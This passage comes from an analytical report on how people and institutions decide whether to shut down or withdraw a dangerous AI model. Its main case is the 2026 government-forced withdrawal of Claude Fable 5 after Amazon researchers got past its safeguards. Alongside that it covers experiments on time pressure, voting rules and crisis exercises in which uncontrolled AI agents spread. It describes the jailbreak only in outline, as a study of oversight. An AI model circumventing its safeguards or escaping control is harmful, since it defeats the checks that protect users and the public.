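Professionals in the first two groups mostly followed their training. Those who believed that an AI was in charge doubted their training, hesitated to act and asked for more intelligence. A small number, who believed that AI could eventually replace their profession, instead took risks and made decisions that went against their training.

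The published accounts differ on two points. Whyte's abstract describes participants from across the United States, while the school's summary also mentions Germany, the United Kingdom and Slovenia, perhaps because the article covers only part of the sample. The abstract states that the effects depended on how much training people had. According to the summary, experience and education influenced how people handled the AI-assisted attack but made no difference when an AI was in charge. If that is right, general emergency training may not prepare people for an incident caused by a model.

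Whyte found similar hesitation in a related study that used two simulations with military and policy professionals. The VCU Wilder School reports that participants became less certain and asked for more intelligence when an AI system had the authority to make decisions, but not when it only assisted people. Whyte argues that experience with the technology would not remove the hesitation, because people are also unsure who is in command and who bears moral responsibility.

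This is the best available evidence on professionals facing an AI crisis, and it suggests that most of them underreact. But Whyte compared different kinds of threat, not different amounts of time, so the study does not show how deadlines affect judgement. His participants also faced an attack from outside, whereas a developer deciding on a shutdown can usually switch its own model off. Asking for more intelligence is an underreaction only if the harm from waiting outweighs the value of the information. The reckless minority is harder to interpret because Whyte did not assign people their beliefs about AI, so those who expected it to replace them may have differed from the others in other ways.

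### From seconds to hours

None of these experiments tests the fourth premise directly. Such a test would have to establish, as Frazier and Yu did in theory, how much a sensible person should change their approach as time runs out, and then measure whether people change it more than that. In a lottery experiment, the odds and payoffs stay on the screen throughout, so the best choice is the same with four seconds as with a minute.

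Kocher and colleagues' mixed gambles come closest, because one option was better on average. In one choice, students could take a certain win of €2 or €4, worth €2.70 on average, or a gamble worth €4.50 on average that carried a 25% chance of losing €6. Time pressure raised the share of choices for the safer, less valuable option by 17 percentage points. In another choice, both options lost money on average. One lost €11.45, and the other was a gamble that lost €13.25 but offered a 15% chance of winning €8. Here time pressure raised the share of choices for the gamble, the worse option, by 25 points.

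Kocher and colleagues suggest that people in a hurry stop weighing the amounts and choose whatever gives them the best chance of avoiding a loss. That makes them too cautious when they can avoid a loss altogether and too reckless when only a gamble could avoid one. An executive who sees a missed launch as a loss could make the second mistake and keep a suspicious model running because no other option offers any chance of launching on time. Time pressure can therefore worsen decisions in either direction, which is not what the fourth premise claims. No experiment described here shows that people shut things down more readily than the lost time justifies.

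Half the students saw the average value of each option next to the button for choosing it. This reduced both errors by about 12 percentage points, whether or not the students had to hurry. But even among the students who saw the averages, time pressure raised the share choosing the bad gamble from 10% to 41%.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to an AI emergency, because almost all the experiments with time limits measured decisions that took seconds. A student with four seconds may not have time to read both options. Engineers with six hours can read every record of the flagged runs several times, but they can't get the result of a test that takes 12 hours, however quickly or calmly they think. Long emergencies also cause strains, such as lost sleep and constant interruptions, that a half-hour laboratory session can't reproduce. The stakes differ too, since Kocher and colleagues'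 students took home €17 on average and nobody else suffered if they chose badly.

Six hours is also enough time to correct some of the errors that haste produces in the laboratory. The team can write down an estimate of the losses, have one engineer argue for the explanation the others have dismissed, and ask whoever set the deadline for more time.

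## A ninety-minute deadline: the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, the United States government forced Anthropic to withdraw its AI model Claude Fable 5 three days after release. The case is still relevant to decisions made before release, because officials judged the model within about a day on thin evidence and reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to respond. Two weeks later, the same administration asked OpenAI to hold back the release of GPT-5.6 over a similar danger.

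Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 together, and both use the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only vetted organizations could use it, mainly to find and fix software weaknesses. Fable 5 was the public version, with safeguards meant to stop it from helping with cyberattacks. A way around such safeguards is called a jailbreak.

### From Amazon's warning to the withdrawal

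The release came on Tuesday 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had tested the safeguards with the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private firms in the preceding weeks, and nobody had found a jailbreak that worked across a wide range of tasks.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then got Fable 5 to point out software flaws that its safeguards should have kept it from discussing. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentioned the finding during a White House call about something else. Officials referred him to Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, and the two spoke the same day.

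Accounts of the next day conflict. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* notes that almost everything on the public record is secondhand and that much of it comes from people with a stake in the dispute. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* has the fullest timeline. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* adds an exchange between Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei.

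| Friday 12 June, Eastern time | Event | Whose account |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the day | Officials spend hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 | An administration official |
| 1 p.m. | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down | An Anthropic source |
| 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives a letter imposing export controls | Anthropic |
| Evening | Amodei tells Lutnick that the models will have to go offline, and Lutnick replies that this is the goal | A US official |
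| About 10 p.m. | Users lose access to Fable 5 | Axios |

The main dispute is over how much warning Anthropic had. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that he refused. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that officials called the export controls a last resort. The Anthropic source says that the caller at 1 p.m. spoke of a "national security threat" but gave no details, and that nobody in government had mentioned such a threat before. In Axios' *They screwed us*, a source close to the company also denies that Anthropic refused to resolve the issue.

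Both sides could be mostly right. Officials may have spent the morning discussing the jailbreak but not described it as a threat to national security until 1 p.m. Without a record of the calls, an outsider can't tell whether Anthropic had 90 minutes to consider the problem or most of a day.

Anthropic's engineers were in Washington by Sunday, but by Tuesday the talks had stalled. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of organizations use Mythos 5 again. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the list had more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after its withdrawal.

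### Why an order about foreigners affected everyone

Lutnick required a government licence before any "foreign person", wherever located, could use the models, and he threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He did not explicitly order Anthropic to switch the models off. American export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. The requirement therefore covered a customer in London, a foreign student in Boston and many of Anthropic's engineers.

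According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. It could be sure of excluding every foreigner only by blocking access for everyone. If the US official's account of the evening call is accurate, Lutnick intended this result.

Lawyers disagree about whether he had the authority. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers it plausible that he did. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more skeptical, because customers receive the model's answers, not the model itself. The order left little room for a milder response, since neither blocking the jailbreak nor suspending Fable 5 alone would have satisfied it.

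The withdrawal was still narrower than an emergency shutdown as defined at the start, because the order did not stop Anthropic's American staff from running the models.

### Whether Anthropic should have complied first

Before the letter arrived, Anthropic had to decide whether to take down its models on the government's word. According to Anthropic's source, officials had told the company almost nothing. But it probably knew what worried them, because Amazon had already reported the jailbreak. By that evening Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration of the technique. The company concluded that the software flaws it exposed were few, minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

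Anthropic also knew that the government might escalate. Axios reports that a couple of weeks earlier, officials had threatened export controls over a foreign organization's access to Mythos. According to Anthropic's side, the company resolved the problem by cutting off the organization's access.

With another day, Anthropic might have learned whether the government had evidence beyond Amazon's report. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported that officials suspected a group linked to China had used Mythos. Anthropic says officials never raised this in their talks about the jailbreak. The suspicion may have come from confusion with the earlier incident, as thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, concludes from later reporting. Anthropic needed officials to say what they knew, because no amount of testing its own model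 could have settled the matter.

Ninety minutes was also too short to fix the model. Anthropic later trained a filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but it wasn't ready until towards the end of the month. In practice, then, the demand to fix or remove the model within 90 minutes required Anthropic to remove it. Anthropic could still have taken narrower measures, such as suspending Fable 5 for the weekend and leaving Mythos 5 available to its vetted users. It could perhaps have sent every coding request to an older model, as it already did with requests that Fable 5's filters blocked, although many customers would have lost what they were paying for.

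thezvi thinks the government's technical case was nonsense, yet argues that Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down first and argued later. Part of the reasoning is practical, since defying officials with this much power was likely to end badly. The rest concerns precedent. If developers get used to stopping a model whenever the government declares an emergency, they will also stop when the emergency is real. thezvi makes an exception for a case in which officials plainly know that the danger is invented and a voluntary withdrawal might become permanent.

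The argument from precedent is the better of the two. A government may have secret intelligence that it can't share in a phone call, so a developer that always insists on seeing the evidence will sometimes wait too long. A weekend's pause also does far less harm than a permanent withdrawal, so a much lower probability of danger is enough to justify it.

Anthropic objects that one narrow jailbreak is no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would halt nearly every new model. It accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wants them to do so through a transparent legal process. The danger is that a government that can stop a model by asserting an emergency has little reason to explain itself. A pause with a fixed end, say Monday evening, would have met much of Anthropic's objection. Officials would have had three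 days to produce their evidence, and Anthropic could have restored the model if they didn't. The press accounts mention no such offer from either side.

Judging Anthropic's decision by the export controls that followed would be outcome bias, but the earlier threat made some retaliation foreseeable. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if the company had paused access. Nobody can check that claim, but on Friday afternoon Anthropic had good reason to take seriously the possibility that pausing would prevent retaliation, even if it was right about the jailbreak.

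### Whether the government should have escalated

When Anthropic kept its models online, the government had to choose between pressing its case and forcing the company to act. The government's evidence was better than critics sometimes allow. Amazon's warning was more credible because it went against Amazon's own financial interest, with at least $13 billion invested in Anthropic. At least five other companies also contacted senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios, but their warnings strengthen the case only if they had found something themselves and weren't just repeating what Amazon had found.

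Officials could also point to Anthropic's own repeated statements that Mythos-class models were too dangerous for the general public, which meant that the safety of Fable 5 depended on its safeguards. Two days before the order, Amodei had also called for mandatory independent testing of advanced models, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. By the government's account, he then dismissed a report that Fable 5's safeguards had failed.

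The case for urgency was that if the safeguards had a hole, someone might soon use it to reach the capabilities that made Mythos dangerous, and every hour gave attackers more time to find it. That argument holds even if Amazon obtained nothing harmful. thezvi, who rejects it in this case, illustrates it with a bear that escapes its cage and eats only a couple of flowers, which matters little except that the bear is loose. DW describes American officials' fear that foreign militaries or intelligence services could exploit software flaws that such models discover. Bessent worried about attacks on the financial system.

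Critics say there was no such hole. Anthropic showed the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security. She said the researchers had asked only what software defenders would normally ask, and that the government's response was "way out of line" with the findings. Anthropic's later tests support her. Several weaker models, including one from OpenAI, found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic was testing its own product, but the tests are simple enough for others to repeat.

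The withdrawal also did harm. Organizations that had been using Mythos 5 to repair their software had to stop. Nolan reports that a British member of parliament said hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5. The order also threatened to shut out the UK AI Security Institute, one of the few outside bodies that had tested the model.

#### What another day could have shown

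On Friday the government could have asked its own specialists to compare Fable 5 with older models, as Anthropic had done within hours. If the older models did equally well, leaving Fable 5 online for the weekend would have given attackers nothing new, at least through the behaviour Amazon reported.

This would not have answered the worry about the bear. To test that, thezvi proposes taking a difficult task that Mythos has completed and weaker models have not, and seeing whether people using the jailbreak on Fable 5 can complete it. The result could have changed the decision either way, so the experiment had value in the sense used earlier. A first attempt would probably have taken no more than a weekend, though if it failed, a cleverer attempt might still have succeeded.

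It is unclear whether the government ran any tests before sending the letter. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. According to S&P Global (2026), he said such evaluations come from the department's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He also said that no other departments had formally reviewed the order, because the rules didn't require it. A US official told Axios that the government ran its own tests once it was clear that the issue needed attention, which could mean before or after the letter. Neither official gave results from any evaluation or test.

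#### Too broad, and perhaps too long

Including Mythos 5 is the hardest part of the order to defend. Its users already had a version with fewer safeguards, so a way around Fable 5's safeguards gave them little new. Cutting them off makes sense only if officials were worried about who the users were, and officials had some reason to worry. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that Anthropic had added about 50 organizations to a government-approved list of 111. One of them was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of having ties to China.

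But officials could have cut off only the organizations they distrusted. They did something similar on 26 June, when they exempted a list of approved users, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Lutnick wrote then that suitable safeguards were in place, so he may have been more reassured than he was two weeks earlier. Even so, a repair to Fable 5 does not obviously affect whether an American bank, or a foreign engineer at Anthropic, can be trusted with Mythos 5. On the public evidence, this part of the order was an overreaction in scope.

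Fable 5 is a less clear-cut case. A suspension of a few days looks defensible if officials had a credible warning about a powerful model and a developer that would not act, but a suspension without an end date is much harder to justify. Lutnick imposed the controls "until further notice" and gave no reasons in his letter, so Anthropic had to work out what would satisfy him. The talks took weeks partly because, according to the US official, CAISI and the National Security Agency judged Anthropic's first changes inadequate. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers consider both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Both statements can be true if the safeguards were strong in general but still allowed the behaviour that worried the government.

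Another drawback is that the new filter blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. If older models could already do everything in Amazon's report, the filter and the 19 days offline improved safety very little, though they may have improved it a good deal if the government had secret evidence of something worse. Christakis's *The Anthropic episode* leaves open whether the order was a legitimate response to a security concern or a disproportionate one. That is reasonable for Fable 5, but secret evidence about a jailbreak would not explain the treatment of Mythos 5.

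#### Who was under pressure

Time pressure explains little of the government's behaviour. Officials imposed the 90-minute deadline on Anthropic, and the letter arrived almost three hours after it expired. They may have needed that time to draft the letter, but the gap suggests that they could have extended the deadline.

Some officials also seem to have favoured drastic action before Amazon called. According to the Washington Post report, the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The administration had been fighting Anthropic for months over the military use of its models. Sacks denies that this dispute influenced the decision, and outsiders can't establish his colleagues' motives. But a government already inclined to impose controls might well have imposed them even if it had taken a week to decide.

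The deadline probably did its damage by leaving Anthropic only refusal or complete withdrawal. In 90 minutes, Anthropic could not repair the safeguards, and the two sides could not test them together. The regulator's six-hour limit in the invented case similarly ruled out a hold and a test. When a company refuses under such a deadline, officials can easily take the refusal as proof that it will never cooperate.

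### GPT-5.6 and a delay before release

Later in June, two White House offices made a milder demand of OpenAI, asking it to offer GPT-5.6 at first only to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the American government had asked a developer to restrict a model before its launch. Nobody had reported a jailbreak, but a source told Axios that officials intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability and they wanted to be sure of its safeguards.

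OpenAI agreed. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff on Wednesday 24 June that this was the best path to a wide release as soon as possible, The Information reports. The preview began on Friday 26 June. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI sent the government the names of proposed customers and received feedback on them. CAISI tested the model while OpenAI's technical staff stayed in Washington to answer questions. The public launch followed on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began and about as soon as Altman had hoped.

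The press accounts do not estimate the losses from the delay. OpenAI complained that the arrangement kept its best tools from developers, businesses and people defending computer systems, and said it should not become the long-term default. But most importantly, nobody lost a tool they already depended on. Some of the delay may also have done little harm, because the company had planned two more weeks of testing by people before the launch anyway.

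The White House insists that OpenAI chose to delay GPT 5.6. An official says in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) that the government neither requires nor grants permission for a release. Perez likewise finds that the delay rested on voluntary agreements. Yet Fable 5 was still offline when OpenAI agreed, so the company knew what refusing might lead to. Kessler made the threat explicit in July, when he told Congress that developers now know his agency has "tools at our disposal". Critics quoted by Roytburg and Nolan object that a system like this has no published criteria and no way to appeal.

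OpenAI cooperated and waited 13 days for a general release, while Anthropic resisted and waited 19 days to restore one. This is weak evidence about whether a company should comply first, because the difference is small and the cases differed in many other ways. But OpenAI's wait does cast doubt on the idea that a quick pause by Anthropic would have ended the matter in a weekend, since OpenAI cooperated, had no reported jailbreak, and still needed almost two weeks.

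A clearer difference between the cases is that the timing made the request more disruptive for Anthropic. OpenAI had to postpone a launch, whereas Anthropic had to withdraw a product that people were already using. In OpenAI's case, officials were willing to ask for a limited release because of the model's capabilities alone. They knew before 9 June what Mythos could do, and the government had spent weeks helping to test Fable 5's safeguards. If they wanted a smaller first group of users, they could have asked for one before there were customers to cut off.

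## How organisations tilt the choice

In June 2026, after looking at the same report of a jailbreak, American officials wanted Fable 5 offline within 90 minutes and Anthropic's executives wanted to leave it running. They disagreed about the evidence, but they also stood to lose different things. Only Anthropic would lose customers if it withdrew the model, while the public might have blamed the officials if somebody had used it to attack a bank. Incentives and procedures can push a shutdown decision in either direction, even when everyone involved judges the evidence well.

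### Who pays for each mistake

In the invented case, the developer should shut the model down if the chance of danger is above 10%, because a shutdown causes total losses of 10 across everyone affected and leaving a dangerous model running causes total losses of 100. A decision-maker who counts only some of those losses will have a different threshold, as these made-up figures show.

| Who decides | Loss counted from a shutdown | Loss counted from a miss | Threshold |
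|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who counts everybody's losses | 10 | 100 | 10% |
| A developer that pays for half the damage | 10 | 50 | 20% |
| The same developer, if a rival would take its customers | 20 | 50 | 40% |
| An official who would take the blame for a miss | 1 | 100 | 1% |

After the monitor's alarm, the chance of danger is 24.6%. The developer with a rival would carry on, although a shutdown would be better overall. The official would order a shutdown, but would also order one if the chance were only 3%, when carrying on would be better.

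Losing customers to a rival hurts the developer much more than it hurts society, because the customers still get a similar product. Missing a launch date also hurts the developer much more than society if the company has already paid for advertising or promised investors a product by the autumn.

People tend to judge decisions by their results, so they are likely to blame whoever left a dangerous model running only if something goes wrong, whereas a shutdown annoys colleagues and customers immediately. Steve Newman writes in Second Thoughts' *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* that a successful precaution leaves no proof that it was necessary. NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 despite warnings about the cold, and everyone aboard died. If NASA had postponed the launch, there would have been no explosion to show that the warnings were right.

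Which kind of blame matters more probably depends on recent events. After the Hugging Face attack, a second miss would have looked much worse for OpenAI than the first, and the company later paused training more than once. Fear of blame may have contributed, but the attack was also good evidence that its models were more dangerous than it had thought.

### Less information and fewer decision-makers

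A threat can also change how an organization makes decisions. Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981), in *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, argue that people under threat take in less information and that control moves up the hierarchy to fewer people. Both changes push the organization towards the response it knows best, a tendency Staw and colleagues call threat rigidity.

In the invented case, the chief executive might take over on Tuesday morning and listen only to the head of security. That would leave out the engineer who remembers a similar configuration error, and anyone who knows how to cut the model off from the internet without stopping it. The company could easily miss that milder response.

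But the familiar response isn't always the drastic one. A developer that has launched ten models on schedule may respond to a threat by launching the eleventh. A government department that has issued export controls for decades may issue another. The order against Fable 5 fits this pattern, although a simpler explanation is that officials had few other tools because, as Perez points out, no American law written specifically for AI gives anyone the power to halt a running system.

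The effect can also reverse. According to Staw and colleagues, a group that blames an outside enemy and expects to win will rally behind its leaders and ignore dissent. If it blames its own failings, or expects to lose, dissent grows and the leaders' control weakens. A developer that trained a misbehaving model is partly to blame for it, so the developer's staff might spend the first hours arguing about whose fault it is, which would delay a shutdown.

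Staw and colleagues built the theory from existing research without running new experiments. Much of their evidence on individuals dates from the 1940s and 1950s, and they acknowledge that the studies use different ideas of threat and control. They also think rigidity can help when a new threat resembles an old one. More than forty years later, DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, found that researchers often cite the theory without following its assumptions, and that they still need to establish which threats produce rigid responses and under what conditions. Threat rigidity is therefore a plausible reason to expect poor decisions in an AI emergency, but it doesn't predict whether a company will stop too much or too little.

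### If anyone can stop the model, or everyone must agree

Suppose five managers can each shut the model down without asking the others. The model is safe, but each manager has an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it is dangerous. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the chance of a mistaken shutdown is 41%.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, named this problem. If each of N people can act alone and each has a probability p of acting by mistake, the chance that at least one does so is

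1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

The group's action depends on whichever member has the most extreme opinion, and in a larger group that opinion is likely to be further from the truth. This can happen even if nobody is selfish or biased. Similarly, the winner of an auction is often the bidder who overestimated the prize's value the most.

A rule that everyone must agree has the opposite effect. Suppose the model really is dangerous and each manager has an 80% chance of recognizing it. If all five have to approve a shutdown, the chance that they will is only 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same problem in reverse, because any one member can block the shutdown. Their example is the United Nations Security Council, where each of the five permanent members can veto most resolutions.

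The table compares these rules with a single manager's decision and a majority vote. The last column uses the costs and the 24.6% chance of danger from the invented case, assuming the managers' mistakes are independent of the monitor's.

| Who can order a shutdown | Chance of stopping a safe model | Chance of stopping a dangerous model | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One manager | 10% | 80% | 7.6 |
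| Any one of five | 41% | Almost 100% | 5.6 |
| Any three of five | 0.9% | 94% | 3.8 |
| All five together | Almost 0% | 33% | 17.4 |

Letting any one of the five stop the model produces four times as many mistaken shutdowns as relying on one manager, but it still leads to a lower average loss. A needless shutdown adds only 10 to the loss, while leaving a dangerous model running adds 90 compared with shutting it down. If the chance of danger were below about 15%, relying on one manager would lead to the lower average loss. Requiring all five to agree to a shutdown is by far the worst rule here. A company that adopts it to prevent overreaction would leave two out of three dangerous models running.

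These figures change if the managers' judgements are correlated, so that they tend to be right or wrong together. If all five believe the same briefing, they act as one manager, stopping a safe model 10% of the time and a dangerous one 80% of the time, whichever rule the company uses. If they follow a shared briefing half the time and otherwise judge independently, the chance that any of them stops a safe model is about 25%, and the chance that all five agree to stop a dangerous one is 56%.

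Correlation between the managers' judgements therefore makes both extreme rules tilt the choice less, but it also removes much of the benefit of asking five people. With the half-shared briefing, a majority would stop a safe model 5% of the time instead of 0.9%. If a threat narrows the information that reaches the managers, as Staw and colleagues expect, their judgements will be more closely correlated and one bad briefing will mislead them all.

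Someone who can act alone can partly correct for the unilateralist's curse by asking why nobody else has acted. Bostrom and colleagues used one model to calculate how large a step's apparent benefit should be before a person takes it alone. If only one person can act, they should do so whenever the step seems to do more good than harm. If two people can act, each should wait until the apparent benefit is 0.54 standard deviations above zero, and if four can, until it is one standard deviation above.

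This reasoning assumes that everyone has looked at equally good evidence. If an engineer on the night shift is the only person who has read the flagged runs, she learns nothing about the model's safety from the silence of four sleeping colleagues. She should stop the model if the evidence is strong enough and let them reverse the decision in the morning. Bostrom and colleagues accept that the unilateralist's curse is milder when people can undo a mistake, though they warn that opponents might then waste effort undoing each other's actions.

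The same mathematics makes a dangerous release more likely when several developers decide independently. Suppose five rival developers each have a similar dangerous model, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one will release its model is 41%, even if none of them cares about profit. Each developer may also reason that holding back achieves little if a competitor will go ahead anyway.

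Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, argues that institutions often keep the curse under control. A researcher who finds a promising drug molecule can pass it on despite possible side effects, because later testing is meant to catch them. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and that future AI fits all three categories. Few institutions check a developer's decision to release a model before it reaches the public, so a mistaken release is harder to catch than a mistaken drug candidate.

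### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, but he was back in the job within days. Newman treats the dismissal as a test case for shutting down a dangerous AI. The board had the formal power to dismiss Altman and used it, but then came under so much pressure that it reversed its decision.

Newman first argues that the people in charge of a shutdown usually have reasons to avoid it. A shutdown harms identifiable people, such as shareholders, employees and customers, while its benefit, a smaller chance of an unknown disaster, is spread across everyone on Earth. At OpenAI, senior employees were about to receive millions of dollars each from a share sale that reportedly valued the company at $86 billion. Altman's departure would have ended the sale.

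He also argues that reluctance can create an emergency, because people can always find a reason to wait for one more analysis and so put the decision off until they have to make it in a hurry. In 2022, NASA left its Artemis I rocket on the launch pad as a storm approached because moving it indoors would have delayed the mission. By the time a hurricane was clearly coming, it was too late to move the rocket.

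According to Newman, OpenAI's board first delayed and then rushed because its members needed enough votes to act. Three of them had gradually lost confidence in Altman but didn't have the votes to remove him. When a fourth, Ilya Sutskever, joined them, they worried that he would change his mind, so they acted quickly and in secret. They failed to prepare key people or give a convincing explanation. Newman bases part of this story on rumour, but it is believable that a voting requirement can make people wait until they have enough votes and then rush for fear of losing them.

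The episode has several weaknesses as evidence about AI shutdowns, though. The journalist Ezra Klein, whom Newman quotes, concluded after interviewing both sides that the dispute was "not about safety" but about whether the board could control Altman. A chief executive also has allies and can bargain for his return. One of Newman's readers objected that the board had support at first and lost it because it gave no good reason for its decision. A developer with records of a model breaking its limits would have a much better case to present to its staff.

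A shutdown faces fewer obstacles before release, when there are no customers to protest and usually fewer organisations to persuade. Newman instead imagines an AI on which much of the economy depends, and notes that stopping every copy of GPT-4 in 2023 would have required help from Microsoft, which ran its own service. Companies don't always give in to commercial pressure. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and paused training, though both steps were milder than a full shutdown and followed a public accident. Newman's argument is strongest when the step is drastic, the evidence is ambiguous and nothing has yet gone wrong.

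### How often people fail to stop

Perez tried to measure how often anyone stops an AI system that is causing harm, using incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. Perez set aside 80 incidents used to develop the method, classified the other 1,400, and excluded 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm. In about 80% of the remaining 1,213, nothing stopped the system.

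| What happened | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Something stopped the system | 241 | 20% |
| Somebody could have stopped it but didn't | 340 | 28% |
| A stop was possible, but nobody had the legal authority | 506 | 42% |
| A stop was possible, but nobody had built the technology | 126 | 10% |

Most of the 241 stops resulted from a decision by a company, a government agency or a court. Automatic technical cutoffs accounted for only 32.

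Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, each classified every incident separately under rules that Perez had fixed in advance. They agreed on what had stopped the system, if anything, in about 80% of cases, and on whether a stop had been possible in about 60%. Corrected for chance agreement, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, they scored 0.46 on the first question and 0.32 on the second. Perez resolved the disagreements under a set procedure, then rechecked 24 mostly difficult cases on which the models had agreed and changed the classification of five.

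The 80% figure overstates how often people underreacted, because Perez counted only stops that interrupted a harm in progress. In 2016, for example, a security robot in a California shopping mall ran into a small child and continued its patrol. The mall withdrew its robots within days, but Perez recorded no stop because the harm was already over. In most of the other cases without a stop, nobody had the authority or technology to make one.

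The 340 unused stops are more relevant to a developer, which can normally switch off its own unreleased model. Compared with the 241 that were used, they suggest that people who could have stopped a harmful system failed to do so about 59% of the time. But some of them may not have known about the harm, and Perez admits that it is hard to tell an unused stop from a missing one.

The database also probably omits cases where a developer quietly stops a model before it does any harm, or needlessly shuts down a safe one, because nobody reports them. It therefore can't show whether underreaction is more common than overreaction. Most of its incidents involve systems already in use, and many concern deepfakes, fraud or biased scoring. Only 120 involve agents that act over many steps with little supervision. Those systems were stopped 32% of the time, compared with 18% for systems with no such autonomy.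 Perez says the evidence can't settle whether this is because people are more wary of autonomous systems or because the systems are more dangerous.

When a plane comes in to land outside set limits, its approach is called unstable, and airline policy requires the pilots to break off the landing, climb away and try again (a go-around). Pilots do this in only about 3% of unstable approaches, a figure that includes cases in which nothing went wrong.

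That widely repeated figure comes from a project that the nonprofit Flight Safety Foundation launched in 2011 to find out why pilots so rarely follow the policy. Blajev and Curtis (2017) wrote its final report, *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*. When the foundation published the report, its vice president Greg Marshall said that about 4% of approaches are unstable and about 3% of those lead to a go-around (Flight Safety Foundation, *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report*, 2017). At those rates, about 400 of every 10,000 approaches would be unstable, and pilots would break off about 12 of them.

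A go-around resembles a hold more than a shutdown, since the plane can usually land a few minutes later. Yet many pilots continue unstable approaches, which suggests that a written rule and an easy way to comply are not enough to make people stop. Pilots who land safely after an unstable approach may also learn that they can ignore the rule. Still, a 3% go-around rate doesn't prove that the other 97% of decisions were wrong. The Flight Safety Foundation's web page *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* calls the failure to go around the leading risk factor in approach and landing accidents, but also warns that a go-around has risks of its own. If the limits are stricter than safety requires, some pilots were right to land.

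### Crisis exercises

Governments and research groups have rehearsed AI emergencies with teams of officials and experts. These exercises resemble an organisation's decisions more than laboratory gambles do, because the players have to share information, argue and agree on a plan.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND, an American policy research organization, ran four times in spring 2025, with 50 players in all. Current and former officials and policy analysts played the president's senior security advisers for two hours. They first learned that a cyberattack had used vehicles, robots and infrastructure to kill 26 people in Los Angeles, and that nobody knew who was behind it. One week later in the game, they heard that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading around the world.

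The players said that uncertainty about further attacks would make them favour more aggressive action, including disruptive preventive steps. This gives some support to the idea that people under threat act more drastically, but the players weren't necessarily overreacting, because the possibility of another attack is a sound reason to do more. In every session they doubted that the country could carry out a wide-scale shutdown of machines and infrastructure, and they wanted ways to shut down only the riskiest systems. They also asked for better estimates of the side effects of emergency measures.

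The players also worried about acting against the wrong enemy. They wanted to prepare for a confrontation if China was behind the attack, but they wanted China's help with containment if a rogue AI was behind it. They doubted they could do both, so a drastic response based on the wrong explanation could have ruled out the right response. They did identify steps that would be useful in either case, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating datacenters that might be compromised.

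The Institute for Security and Technology's exercise in Washington on 8 April 2025 started closer to a decision made before release. Players representing American agencies and foreign governments received ambiguous intelligence that an AI laboratory might have lost control of a system. Later reports added signs of foreign interference and a possible Chinese breakthrough. The teams struggled to verify the intelligence and to agree on a proportionate response. One participant, Peter Huang, complained that no plan or manual existed for any of it. The institute's account doesn't give the number of players or how many favoured a shutdown.

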